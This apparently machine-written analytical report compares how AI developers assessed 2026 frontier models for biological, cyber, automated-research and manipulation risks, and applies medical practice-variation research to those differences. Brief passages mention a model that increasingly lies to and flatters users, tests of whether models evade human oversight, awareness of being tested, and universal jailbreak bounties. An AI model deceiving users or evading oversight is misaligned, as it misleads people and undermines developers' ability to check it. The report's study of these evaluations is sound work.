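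There are good reasons for both rules. An attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once, so allowing more attempts gives a better idea of what is possible. But OpenAI points out that repeated attempts are easier for defenders to detect, which makes consistency on the first attempt worth measuring too. Comparing one company's pass@12 with another's pass@1 is misleading, and even the rule used for a single test can be unclear. For Anthropic's results on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises, the Future of Life Institute gives the rule as pass@10 in one place and as pass@1 over ten trials in another. The task in the table would score 65 percent under the first rule and 10 percent under the second.

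Test results also depend on how much computing power a model can use. The UK AI Security Institute let GPT-5.5 process up to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt on its simulated networks, and up to 50 million on narrower tasks. Performance was still improving at those limits. But Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests with the extra thinking of Deep Think mode than without it, so a developer that tests only the mode it expects to be strongest could miss the model's best performance.

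Anthropic also gave credit for partial success. It had Opus 4.7 try five times to turn each of 50 kinds of crash in the Firefox browser into a working attack, and awarded half a point for partial control. Opus 4.7 gained partial control much less often than Mythos Preview but more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, an improvement that all-or-nothing scoring would not have counted.

The verdicts are even more varied than those on biology:

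- OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in the "High" tier. The model found credible flaws in well-defended software during searches that lasted several days, but it did not build a complete working attack, which counted against "Critical".
- Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its alert threshold, an early warning, but not the capability threshold itself.
- Meta rated the risk from Muse Spark as moderate, because the model did not materially change the threat from cyberattacks.
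- Anthropic's framework had no threshold to apply to cyber risk. The company judged Opus 4.7 to be about as capable as Opus 4.6, and said that it had experimented with reducing cyber abilities during training.
- xAI assigned no tier, and reported that Grok 4.1 was well below human experts.

Z.ai reported GLM 5's score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public test of finding flaws in real software, as a measure of the model's quality. Anthropic ran the same test on Opus 4.7 as part of its risk assessment. Z.ai therefore had evidence relevant to risk, but it did not publish a judgement about whether the score showed a dangerous capability.

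### Automated AI research

A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up AI development so much that safety testing could not keep pace. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all assessed this risk. They used very different evidence, but all four concluded that their models fell short of the level of concern.

Google relied mainly on RE-Bench, a public set of seven research tasks that each take a person several hours. It left out two because they require internet access, and scored the model on the other five against human-written solutions. The model's average score was below Google's alert threshold. Outsiders can repeat this test with another model, but five tasks cover little of what researchers do. Google treats a low score as evidence that the model is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. A high score would be harder to interpret, since a model could master the five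 tasks and still be a poor researcher.

OpenAI drew most of its evidence from work inside the company. In one test, GPT-5.5 had to find the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Its median score was 50.5 percent. Another test used 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did best of the three models OpenAI compared, solving 5.8 percent. These tasks are realistic, but outsiders cannot repeat them because they depend on private code and records. OpenAI's threshold is the ability of a good mid-career research engineer.

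Anthropic combined a trend with the judgement of its staff. It looked for a sustained doubling in the rate of progress, using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch that tracks models' overall ability over time. The line through Anthropic's earlier models rises by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above that line, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. Anthropic also asked whether the model could replace its researchers, especially senior ones, and the official in charge of its safety policy judged that the model was not close to doing so. Anthropic also ran research tasks but did not base its verdict on them.

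Staff judgement addresses the question of replacement most directly, but outsiders cannot easily check it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's reasoning about the earlier Opus 4.6. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees know the work better than any outside examiner could, but the sample was small and they work for the company whose model they were judging.

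Meta used standard tests, including MLE-Bench, a collection of data science competitions that OpenAI also uses. It kept the competitions out of Muse Spark's training data and cut off the model's internet access so it could not look up the answers. Meta concluded that the model was too limited to do the long, creative work that could speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to evaluate it.

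### How silence changes the measured spread

For the biological verdicts, counting "nothing reported" as an answer gives a diversity index, D, of:

D = 1 − (3/9)² − (1/9)² − (1/9)² − (4/9)² = 0.67

Leaving out the four silent developers gives:

D = 1 − (3/5)² − (1/5)² − (1/5)² = 0.56

The normalised form, D*, uses four possible answers when silence is included and three when it is not. The next table gives both measures for all three risks. It places Anthropic's cyber assessment under "no tier", and Meta's "moderate" verdicts on cyber risk and AI research under "below threshold".

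| | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Below threshold | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| No tier | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing reported | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| D, all nine developers | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| D, without the silent ones | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0 |
| D*, all nine developers | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| D*, without the silent ones | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0 |

For AI research, the developers seem to disagree a good deal when silence counts as an answer, but those that gave an answer agree completely. Excluding the silent companies has a smaller effect for biology, and for cyberattacks it raises D*.

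D might also be different if the silent companies had published verdicts. For biology, it would fall to 0.37 if all four had concluded that their models required safeguards, because seven of the nine developers would then agree. It would be 0.67 if the four verdicts had made the three groups equal in size. The published record is therefore compatible with both fairly broad agreement and the greatest possible disagreement.

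Z.ai published no details of safety tests on GLM 5, but it presumably ran some, because it told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version that went through its final safety tests. Chinese companies may tell regulators things that they do not publish, but the Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses severe risks of this kind or sets out how to assess them. Mistral, whose models anyone can download, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the businesses using its models can build in the controls they need. That is a reason for leaving safeguards to those businesses, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no test results.

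The sheets also show that OpenAI released the version that had gone through its final tests, an answer that a printing error had removed from the Institute's survey. Between four and eight of the nine companies therefore released the version they had tested last.

Even without the problem of silence, verdicts are a poor measure of practice, because each one reflects both the model's ability and the company's way of testing it. The clearest case is AI research, where the four verdicts are identical, so D is 0. But the companies relied on different types of evidence. Google and Meta mainly used standard tests, OpenAI used internal tasks, and Anthropic used a trend and staff judgement. Calculated from these types of evidence, D is 0.63 and D* is 0.94. This second calculation is the relevant one for Wennberg's argument.

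### Human uplift trials

Most of these tests measure what a model can do alone. A human uplift trial measures how much the model helps people by comparing the work of a group that has access to it with that of a group that doesn't. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only Anthropic, out of seven companies, had reported one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. With groups this small, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

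A year later, none of the nine companies had reported an uplift trial for its flagship model. This apparent agreement depends on which model the index covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes two uplift trials, as does its April card for Mythos Preview. One Mythos Preview trial concerned a virology protocol and the other a catastrophic biological scenario. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic used only expert red-teaming and tests of the model itself.

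Google's practice is also hard to classify as a yes or no. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory to see whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices more than the internet alone did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial. Google used the preliminary results in its Gemini 3 Pro report, but the Gemini 3.1 Pro card does not mention them. The Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial by OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card.

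A count of flagship models therefore shows no trials among nine, while a count of companies over the previous year shows at least two that had run a trial or drawn on one. The count by company is more informative because trials with people are slow and expensive, so a company might reasonably run one for a major advance in ability and skip it for a lesser model.

### Outside testing, bug bounties and manipulation

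Developers also differ in whom they invite to test a model before release. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute, which looked at cyber abilities and the model's behaviour. OpenAI named five organisations for GPT-5.5, Google named three for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta named eight for Muse Spark. xAI did not name any. Z.ai was the only company to say that it had commissioned no such testing. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral published nothing on the subject.

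The number of testers is a weak guide to how thorough the testing was, because testers may have had little time or a narrow task. OpenAI reported that its longest outside test of GPT-5.5 lasted between two and three weeks, but SecureBio's biology testing took eight days. SecureBio also tested versions that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat the tests on the final version. It did not systematically check how easily users could get around the safeguards, so its findings about the model's abilities are firmer than those about the safeguards.

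The Institute found no mention, for any of the nine models, of an independent review of whether the company's own tests were sound, which is different from testing the model itself. METR's review of Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6 shows that such a review is possible, and again that whether a researcher finds one can depend on which model they pick.

Some companies also pay outsiders to attack a model after release, through bug bounty programmes. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a single method that reliably defeats its safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biological questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for a wider range of faults in its AI products. xAI's programme covers only ordinary security flaws, not unsafe behaviour by the model. It is unclear whether Meta's programme covers catastrophic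 risks, because the Institute credits it with doing so in the summary of the index but describes it in the sheets as limited to privacy and security. The Institute found no public programme at the other four companies.

The companies do not even agree on what to measure when they test for manipulation. Google ran experiments with people to see whether Gemini could change their beliefs. On one measure, the odds of a change were up to 3.6 times as high as without AI. Gemini 3 Pro had produced the same figure, and Google judged that it was below its alert threshold. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run influence campaigns, using one scenario about discouraging voting and another about political polarisation. It found that people would still have to direct most of the steps. Under the same heading, xAI measured how often Grok 4.1 lies or flatters users, and reported an increase in both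 deception and manipulation.

OpenAI reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5. Meta reported none under that name, but its cyber assessment tested for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. A single table row for manipulation would hide these differences, which matter because a model that flatters its users isn't necessarily good at running a propaganda campaign.

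Several developers also test whether a model would evade human oversight. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show.

### What changed in later models

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had released several newer models. Their documents show that some contrasts have lasted and others have narrowed.

The contrast over AI research remained in the summer. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic again compared the model with its own engineers and with a trend, and said that METR's outside tests were consistent with its conclusion. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was neither close to replacing its researchers and engineers nor dramatically speeding up their progress.

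Anthropic has also made more use of comparisons between its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion on the model not surpassing the company's most capable one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, found this reasonable but regretted that the company had used it to justify skipping some manual tests. The approach saves work, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

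Anthropic's verdict on biology has stayed in the same category. It treats Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, as having CB-1 abilities, according to R&D World, and it concluded that the more permissive Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. In an independent review of the CB-2 verdict, MCNAIR points out that the verdict depends heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from Opus 4.8 in May. Another company would find it harder to reproduce a verdict that depends on experts' time than a score on a fixed set of questions.

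OpenAI has changed how it reports elicitation. The GPT-5.6 card shows how performance changes with the amount of thinking the model does, instead of giving a single score. OpenAI says this gives a fuller picture. If other developers did the same, readers could compare two models at the same level of effort and spot cases like Gemini's, where more thinking made the result worse.

OpenAI's cyber risk rating has risen by a tier with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The company released it for defensive work such as reviewing code, blocked it from creating attacks, and planned to give trusted users more access later. Anthropic restricts access to its strongest model in much the same way, though it describes the risk differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1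 and Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Selected American organisations can apply by invitation for access to Mythos for life sciences.

Newer scores can also be easy to misuse. On its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic gives results with safeguards switched on unless it notes otherwise. This suits customers but makes the scores a poor basis for comparing dangerous abilities.

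### Differences that remain without the silent developers

Among the five companies that published risk tests for the models in the index, these differences in practice remain:

- **Doubt about biological risk.** Anthropic and Meta required safeguards because they could not rule out serious help to an attacker. Google did not, because it judged the model's help to be incomplete.
- **Refusals.** Anthropic, Meta and xAI tested versions without refusal training. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers on one of its own tests.
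- **The human standard.** OpenAI used the median expert, an expert consensus or the 80th percentile, depending on the test. Google compared the model with information on the web.
- **Attempts.** A pass on a cyber test could require success on a single attempt or just one success in up to 30.
- **Cyber thresholds.** OpenAI, Google and Meta assigned a level of risk. Anthropic and xAI did not.
- **Evidence on AI research.** Google and Meta used standard tests, OpenAI used its own engineering problems, and Anthropic used a trend and staff judgement. xAI reported nothing.
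- **Uplift trials.** Anthropic ran them for some models and not for others, and Google drew on an industry trial. The other three reported none for their flagships.
- **Outside testers.** The number of organisations that a company named ranged from one to eight, and xAI named none.
- **Manipulation.** Google measured changes in people's beliefs, Anthropic the ability to run influence campaigns, and xAI lying and flattery. OpenAI and Meta reported no separate assessment.

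## Telling missing knowledge apart from other causes of difference

In Wennberg's argument, a difference in practice is a sign of missing knowledge only after the other explanations have been ruled out. The five companies that published risk tests for their 2026 flagships differed in how they handled refusals, counted attempts and dealt with doubtful results. At least seven causes other than missing knowledge could explain these differences, and each would produce a pattern that a researcher can check for.

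### Seven rival causes

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model ability | Developers test more and add more safeguards as their models get stronger | Developers differ even though one outside tester finds their models equally able |
| Open or closed weights | Developers that let people download a model rely on tests before release, while others rely on filters and monitoring | Developers that all keep their weights closed still differ |
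| Law | Practice follows the country and changes when a law takes effect | Developers under the same law differ |
| Money and staff | Richer companies do more of whatever is expensive | The step is cheap, or richer companies do less of it |
| Tolerance for risk | A cautious developer is strict about every decision | The same developer is strict about one risk and lax about another of similar severity |
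| Competition | Practice loosens around a release, or after a rival loosens its own | Practice stays the same whatever rivals do |
| Willingness to disclose | Documents differ although the work does not | Someone with inside access finds the same difference in the work |

Model ability, the counterpart of illness in the medical studies, clearly affects which tests a developer runs. Anthropic ran uplift trials for its strongest model, Mythos Preview, but not for the weaker Opus 4.7. But ability cannot explain why developers score refusals differently, because testers can use any of the scoring methods on any model.

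Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its filters and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot take it back. So a developer that plans an open release has good reason to test how the model behaves after further training, and less reason to build monitoring. But an open release has no obvious bearing on how many attempts a test should allow.

Law is easy to rule out as the cause of some differences. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, yet they relied on different types of evidence about automated AI research. Law is harder to rule out as a cause of differences in how companies word their promises. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to prefer "may"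 to "will", regardless of what its engineers know.

Money does not explain why developers differ in their governance promises. Google DeepMind and Meta have far more to spend than Naver and G42 but score lower for governance. Money could still explain differences in expensive work, such as months of red-teaming by biologists.

If one company were simply more cautious than another, the difference should appear in all its decisions, just as general ill health in a Vermont town should have raised the rates of most operations. The published scores allow a rough test. Across the twelve companies, the correlation between governance and risk treatment, which covers safeguards, is 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A general cause may well explain this, but it could as easily be staff or a habit of writing things down as caution. The correlation between governance and risk analysis is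 only 0.37, too weak to distinguish from chance with twelve companies. Meta, for example, ranks second for risk analysis and ninth for governance.

Several companies' safety frameworks take competitors into account. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a Meta model might not meet it if a rival's model were equally dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had reached the same level of ability without those safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. The Frontier Model Forum has defended such flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

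Timing can also be evidence that competition caused a difference. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, between the two versions, and the model's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Commercial pressure fits that sequence better than a discovery about testing does, although the dates alone cannot prove it. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results, so anyone comparing documents at the time could have wrongly concluded that xAI had not run the tests.

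### Whether poor decisions explain the medical differences

Medical researchers have spent decades testing such rival causes. One obvious possibility was that doctors in high-use areas performed more procedures that their patients did not need. In *Does Inappropriate Use Explain Geographic Variations in the Use of Health Care Services?*, Chassin and colleagues (1987) tested this explanation for coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries), carotid endarterectomy (surgery to clear an artery in the neck) and endoscopy of the upper digestive tract. They randomly sampled Medicare patients who had undergone one of these procedures in 1981 in areas of high, average and low use, then compared the patients' medical records with ratings of when each procedure is appropriate.

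According to Casparie (1996), in *The ambiguous relationship between practice variation and appropriateness of care*, the ratings came from a panel of physicians who read a review of the evidence and scored each possible reason for a procedure from 1 to 9. They then met to discuss their scores and scored each reason again. A procedure counted as appropriate if the average score for the patient's situation was at least 7, and as inappropriate if it was 3 or less.

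Doctors in the high-use area performed angiography 2.3 times as often as doctors in the low-use area, but the quality of their decisions was similar. The procedures were appropriate in 72 percent of cases in the high-use area and 81 percent in the low-use area. Casparie gives the rates as 50 and 22 procedures per 10,000 people, of which 18 and 15 percent were inappropriate. Without the inappropriate procedures, the rates would have been 41 and 18.7, so the high-use area would still have had 2.2 times as many. Inappropriate care was common in both high-use and low-use areas, and 32 percent of all the neck operations were inappropriate.

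A follow-up in 23 neighbouring counties gave less clear results. Inappropriate use accounted for 28 percent of the variance in angiography, but the researchers detected no effect on the variance in the other two procedures. Casparie reports a critic's objection that the data were too sparse for a fair test. Both studies also covered only people who had undergone a procedure, so they missed patients who needed one and never had it.

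These results are compatible with the professional uncertainty hypothesis. If experts consider many decisions defensible, two areas can have very different rates without either doing much that a panel would condemn. Guadagnoli, Landrum and Normand (2001) found direct support for this among 44,294 heart attack patients treated at hospitals in 95 American regions. Most of the variation in angiography came from patients for whom it was optional or of uncertain value. However, rates varied about as much among patients who clearly needed it. So for the same procedure in the same regions, doctors lacked evidence about some patients and failed to act on known evidence about others.

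### Enthusiasm in place of uncertainty

Chassin later proposed that doctors differ because some are enthusiasts for a procedure (Love, 2013, *Variation in medical practice*). On this view, an individual doctor may feel no uncertainty. Research in Manitoba, Canada, divided physicians into "believers" and "non-believers" in tonsillectomy (Evans, 2009, *There's No Reason for It, It's Just Our Policy*). Confident disagreement can still be a sign of missing knowledge, because a profession may lack evidence while each member feels sure. The prostate surgeons in Maine firmly held opposite theories, and research later favoured one.

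Other findings are harder to reconcile with Wennberg's view. Love cites a study of breast cancer screening in which regional rates varied equally for all age groups, even though doctors had clearer advice about the benefits for some ages than others. Casparie compared specialists in ten Dutch hospitals and found no obvious difference in variation between four procedures with supposedly clear reasons for use and five with less clear ones. If missing evidence were the main cause, variation should have been smaller where the evidence was better, as it is for hip fractures.

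The economists Folland and Stano challenged the hypothesis with a statistical model that separated doctors' beliefs about treatment from the extra demand that doctors create for their own services. According to Love, they applied it to data from Michigan and concluded in 1989 that practice style had relatively little influence on the total use of physicians' services, both on whether people saw a doctor and on how much care followed. But areas with similar totals can still differ in how often particular operations are performed, because a high rate for one operation can offset a low rate for another.

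Wennberg also argued that doctors change their habits when they learn how their rates compare with others', which suggests that they had lacked information. But a review of trials of such feedback found a median improvement of only 5 percent on yes-or-no measures of good practice, and Love thinks this weakens the hypothesis. It does so only partly, because learning that they operate more than their neighbours doesn't tell doctors which rate is better for patients.

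### Working conditions, and people who move

Westert and Groenewegen (1999), in *Medical practice variations*, shifted attention to doctors' working conditions. They listed hospital resources, how doctors and hospitals are paid, the number of available patients and professional uncertainty, and argued that combinations of these produce local standards of care. Uncertainty leaves room for doctors to differ, while shared conditions and the wish for colleagues' approval lead doctors in the same place to practise alike. Groenewoud and colleagues describe a later version with three possible mechanisms: local doctors hire people who think as they do, newcomers slowly take on local habits, or newcomers quickly adjust to local rules and payments.

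Researchers can separate the effects of people and places by following people who move. Suppose a patient moves from an area where care costs $8,000 a year on average to one where it costs $10,000. The patient's costs would stay the same if they depended only on the patient's health and wishes, and would rise by $2,000 if they depended only on the place. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, used this reasoning on Medicare patients over 65. They attributed 40 to 50 percent of the geographic variation to patients and the rest to places, so the typical rise in this example would be $1,000 to $1,200.

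Comparing the same people before and after they move reduces the problem of unmeasured illness in Wennberg's early studies, because a person's health and preferences stay much the same whether or not a researcher can measure them. But the share of variation due to place still includes the effects of bed supply, payment, habits and beliefs, so it is only an upper limit on what doctors' missing knowledge could explain.

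Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed cardiologists instead. Cardiologists who started in the same region and later moved to different ones had practised similarly before they moved. If the rate of using a treatment was 10 percentage points higher in the new region than in the old one, a newcomer's rate rose by 6 to 8 points in the first year and then stopped changing. Molitor concluded that surroundings explain 60 to 80 percent of the regional differences in physicians' behaviour. Of the three mechanisms that Groenewoud and colleagues describe, quick adjustment fits this pattern best, because slow learning would have continued after the first year.

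Evans describes early research that seems to contradict this, in which surgeons who moved kept their pattern of operations. Perhaps surgeons have more freedom to decide alone than cardiologists, who depend more on a hospital's equipment. Research from Manitoba also suggests that supply is only part of the explanation. When a surgeon arrived in an area, the total amount of surgery rose, but when one left, the remaining surgeons worked more and the rate stayed the same. It should have fallen if the number of surgeons determined it.

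In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) asked doctors and patients how they would respond to written descriptions of cases, and compared the answers with spending in each area. Physicians' beliefs about treatment were among the factors most closely associated with regional spending. This is consistent with Molitor's result if colleagues and local conditions shape what doctors believe, so that a cardiologist who moves takes on new beliefs as well as new equipment. Asking about beliefs comes closer to measuring missing knowledge than counting procedures does, but it also picks up beliefs that good evidence already contradicts.

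Something similar is possible in AI, since safety researchers change employers. If a tester who allowed ten attempts per question at one company allows only one at the next, the employer's budget or rules probably matter more than the tester's views. If the new employer's tests change soon after the tester arrives, the tester's views are the more likely cause. But there are few such people, and much of what they know is confidential.

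### Finding the stage at which differences arise

A difference in the final decision may have started much earlier. In *Attributing practice variation by its sources*, Schippa, Gaspar and colleagues (2023) studied where differences in the treatment of varicose veins began in the Netherlands, where patients need a general practitioner's referral to see a specialist. They used 2017 claims for about 5.1 million people insured by the country's largest health insurer, grouped into 90 postcode regions.

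For each region, they estimated the probabilities of a first visit to a specialist, of treatment, and of treatment among people who had made a visit. They adjusted these for signs of medical need, such as age and obesity, and for characteristics they took to reflect preferences, such as sex and income. Then they calculated how much each probability varied between regions.

The coefficient of variation was 0.87 to 0.96 for a first visit but only 0.14 to 0.25 for treatment among those who had made one. For treatment among all insured people it was 0.65 to 0.74, lower than for visits. Specialists had therefore reduced the variation that reached them. Someone who studied only operations would probably have attributed to specialists differences that began with referrals or with patients' own decisions to seek help. Those two sources cannot be separated using the claims data, and 5,345 treated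 patients had no recorded first visit, probably because it took place before 2017.

AI developers also decide in stages: which dangers to test for, how to run the tests, what the results mean, and whether to release the model. Their assessments of automated AI research reached identical verdicts using different types of evidence, so the last stage varied less than an earlier one, as it did with varicose veins.

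### Wide spread and uniformly low scores

In the calculation from SaferAI's scores, the gap between the median and the peer ceiling was wider for governance than for risk analysis. On Wennberg's reading, this would mean that developers know least about governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite. They call governance an adoption problem, because developers can copy the risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had. Defining how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, and measuring whether a model exceeds it, is what they call an innovation problem, because it may require methods that nobody has yet invented.

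In Wennberg's category of effective care, variation in the use of beta-blockers reflected a failure to adopt known practice. Where nobody has a good method, everyone may do equally badly, so there may be little variation. The best score therefore helps show whether a good method exists, which the spread alone does not.

| Best score | Typical score | Likely reading | Example from the frameworks |
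|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Known practice that most have adopted | Rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model: ten of twelve companies score at least 50% |
| High | Low | Known practice that few have adopted | A management risk committee: the best score is 90% and the median is 0% |
| Low | Low | Perhaps no good method exists | Measurable limits for safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks: nobody scores above 10% |

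Security and misuse safeguards test this reading better than governance and risk analysis do, because the same researcher gave the initial scores for both, while different researchers did so for governance and risk analysis. Security staff can draw on decades of work in other companies, and Amazon scores 74 percent on security for nearly three pages of detail that name particular encryption standards, while xAI and Naver score zero. Safeguards against misuse have no such history, and the best score there is 40 percent. The distinction between adoption and innovation predicts this pattern.

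### Where this reading is weak

Some of the lowest scores are not evidence of missing knowledge, because companies can all decline to do something they know how to do. Hardly any company earns credit for committing to look for previously unknown risks. Yet Stelling and colleagues point out that researchers have published methods for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers search for dangers that nobody has listed, and that an early version of OpenAI's framework assigned staff to find new categories of risk. All twelve companies also score zero on promising not to interfere with outside testers' reports, though such a promise requires no scientific advance.

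A wide spread in scores may reflect both a failure to adopt a practice and missing knowledge about how to do it well. Anthropic and Naver score 100 and 90 percent for stating how often they will test their models, while seven companies score 10 percent or less. The promised schedules also differ, with Naver committing to a test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, and Microsoft to one at least every six months. Neither interval has an obvious scientific basis, so even if every company adopted a schedule, they might not know which schedule is adequate.

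Legal caution may also explain the low scores for risk analysis. A broken numerical limit is easier to prove than a broken vague promise, so a developer may have a number but leave it out of its framework. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card includes numerical levels of concern, which supports this suspicion. But setting a trigger for one test is much easier than deciding how great a chance of disaster is acceptable, so the card shows only that part of the supposedly missing method exists.

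The most serious objection concerns the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from a scheme based on other industries and describe as aspirational. This helps explain the high ceiling for governance, because a bank's committee structure can be copied into any company. It may also explain the low ceiling for risk analysis. The criteria require developers to express acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, which suits an industry with records of past accidents. A developer without records of past AI disasters to draw on may score badly because the criterion doesn't fit, even if a different approach would work. In medicine, judgments also depend on who the judges are. Casparie reports that panels of doctors who performed a procedure approved of it for more reasons than panels of doctors who referred patients for it.

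No one has shown that these governance practices make AI models safer. Trials supported the use of beta-blockers, but the case for risk committees rests on experience in other fields, and a developer could doubt in good faith that a committee designed for a bank would catch a dangerous model. Calling the governance gap an adoption failure assumes that the practice would work once adopted. The distinction between missing knowledge and failed adoption is still useful for deciding what evidence to look for, but two numbers from a scorecard are not enough to determine which problem a developer has.

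### What developers say they do not know

AI developers sometimes give their reasons, as the prostate surgeons in Maine did, and these can be evidence of uncertainty even without variation between developers. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere's framework describes studies of whether AI could act autonomously and cause harm as "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and does not attach a level of acceptable risk to them. Meta hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research into the science of evaluation and ways to quantify risks and benefits.

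A company's admission of ignorance is less credible when it excuses the company from a duty. Cohere says it left autonomy out of its framework because the research is weak, but leaving it out also saves the company work. Anthropic's and Meta's doubts about biological weapons are more credible because they led the companies to add safeguards, which cost money and inconvenience customers.

It also matters whether a developer is uncertain about one model or about the test itself, because only uncertainty about the test bears on Wennberg's hypothesis. A developer may have to say "We cannot rule out the risk" about a model even with an excellent test. If the invented model Heron had scored 59 percent, with a margin of error of four points, its developer could not have ruled out a true score above the 60 percent warning line. That would be a borderline case, like a patient whose symptoms fall between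 two diagnoses. "Our method is immature" is about the test and applies to every model. OpenAI's warning that a model's awareness of being tested limits what results can show is also about method, as is Google DeepMind's remark about its thresholds.

Developers' statements of doubt about a method can help confirm a gap in knowledge. The absence of such statements is not evidence that the method works, because developers that stay silent may be just as uncertain.

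### A decision procedure

Groenewoud and colleagues apply Wennberg's reasoning in a fixed order, asking first about medical need, then patients' preferences, then supply. A version for AI developers needs more steps and must let the analyst stop without an answer.

1. **Is there a difference in practice?** If one developer is silent, or only the wording of promises differs, record the practice as unknown.
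2. **Do the cases differ?** Compare models of similar ability and with the same kind of release. If the difference disappears, it was warranted.
3. **Do outside pressures account for it?** Check whether it follows the law, budgets or rivals' releases.
4. **Do the developers want different things?** If they agree on the facts but accept different amounts of risk, more evidence about testing will not bring them together.
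5. **Has anyone shown that one practice works better?** If so, the developers that do not follow it have failed to adopt it.
6. **Is there separate evidence that nobody knows?** Look for developers' statements about their methods, or for experts who disagree when they judge the same case. If there is none, call the difference unexplained.

The last step prevents missing knowledge from becoming a residual category, in the way that unwarranted variation did in medicine.

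Developers differ in how they treat refusals. OpenAI counted them as correct answers on one biology test, while three other developers tested versions of their models that do not refuse. OpenAI gave outside testers a version without refusal training, so a lack of ability does not explain this difference, and cost probably doesn't either. The procedure stops at step 5 because testing a version that does not refuse reveals more, and OpenAI did not report doing so on that test.

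Developers that set different limits on the number of attempts in cyber tests may have different kinds of attacker in mind. Unless they publish their reasons, readers can't tell why the limits differ.

For automated AI research, the procedure reaches step 6 and identifies an open question. Nobody has shown whether standard tests, internal tasks or staff judgement best predicts a model's effect on the pace of research. METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that Anthropic relied on staff judgement once its tests had become too easy. A developer with a better method would probably have used it, so this difference is the strongest candidate for missing knowledge among those in the 2026 records.

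## Giving the same case to different assessors

Even a careful comparison of records leaves some doubt about whether the cases were alike. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work because its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said it saw no need for a slowdown, because it considered its safeguards strong enough. The companies may disagree about when to pause, or they may have decided differently only because they were judging different models. Giving the same case to several assessors removes this doubt, because any difference between their answers must come from the assessors and their methods.

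### Three examinations for tonsillectomy

In 1934 the American Child Health Association reported a test of this kind. Of 1,000 randomly sampled New York schoolchildren, about 11 years old, 611 had already had their tonsils removed. School doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174 of them. The association then had a second group of doctors examine the children the first group had not selected, and a third group examine those the second had not selected. *Clinical Decision Making Part I* (White and Nanan, 2003) gives the counts for the first two rounds, and the counts for the third can be calculated from the 65 children whom no group had selected.

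| Round | Children examined | Recommended for surgery | Share | Children left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 389 | 174 | 45% | 215 |
| 2 | 215 | 99 | 46% | 116 |
| 3 | 116 | 51 | 44% | 65 |

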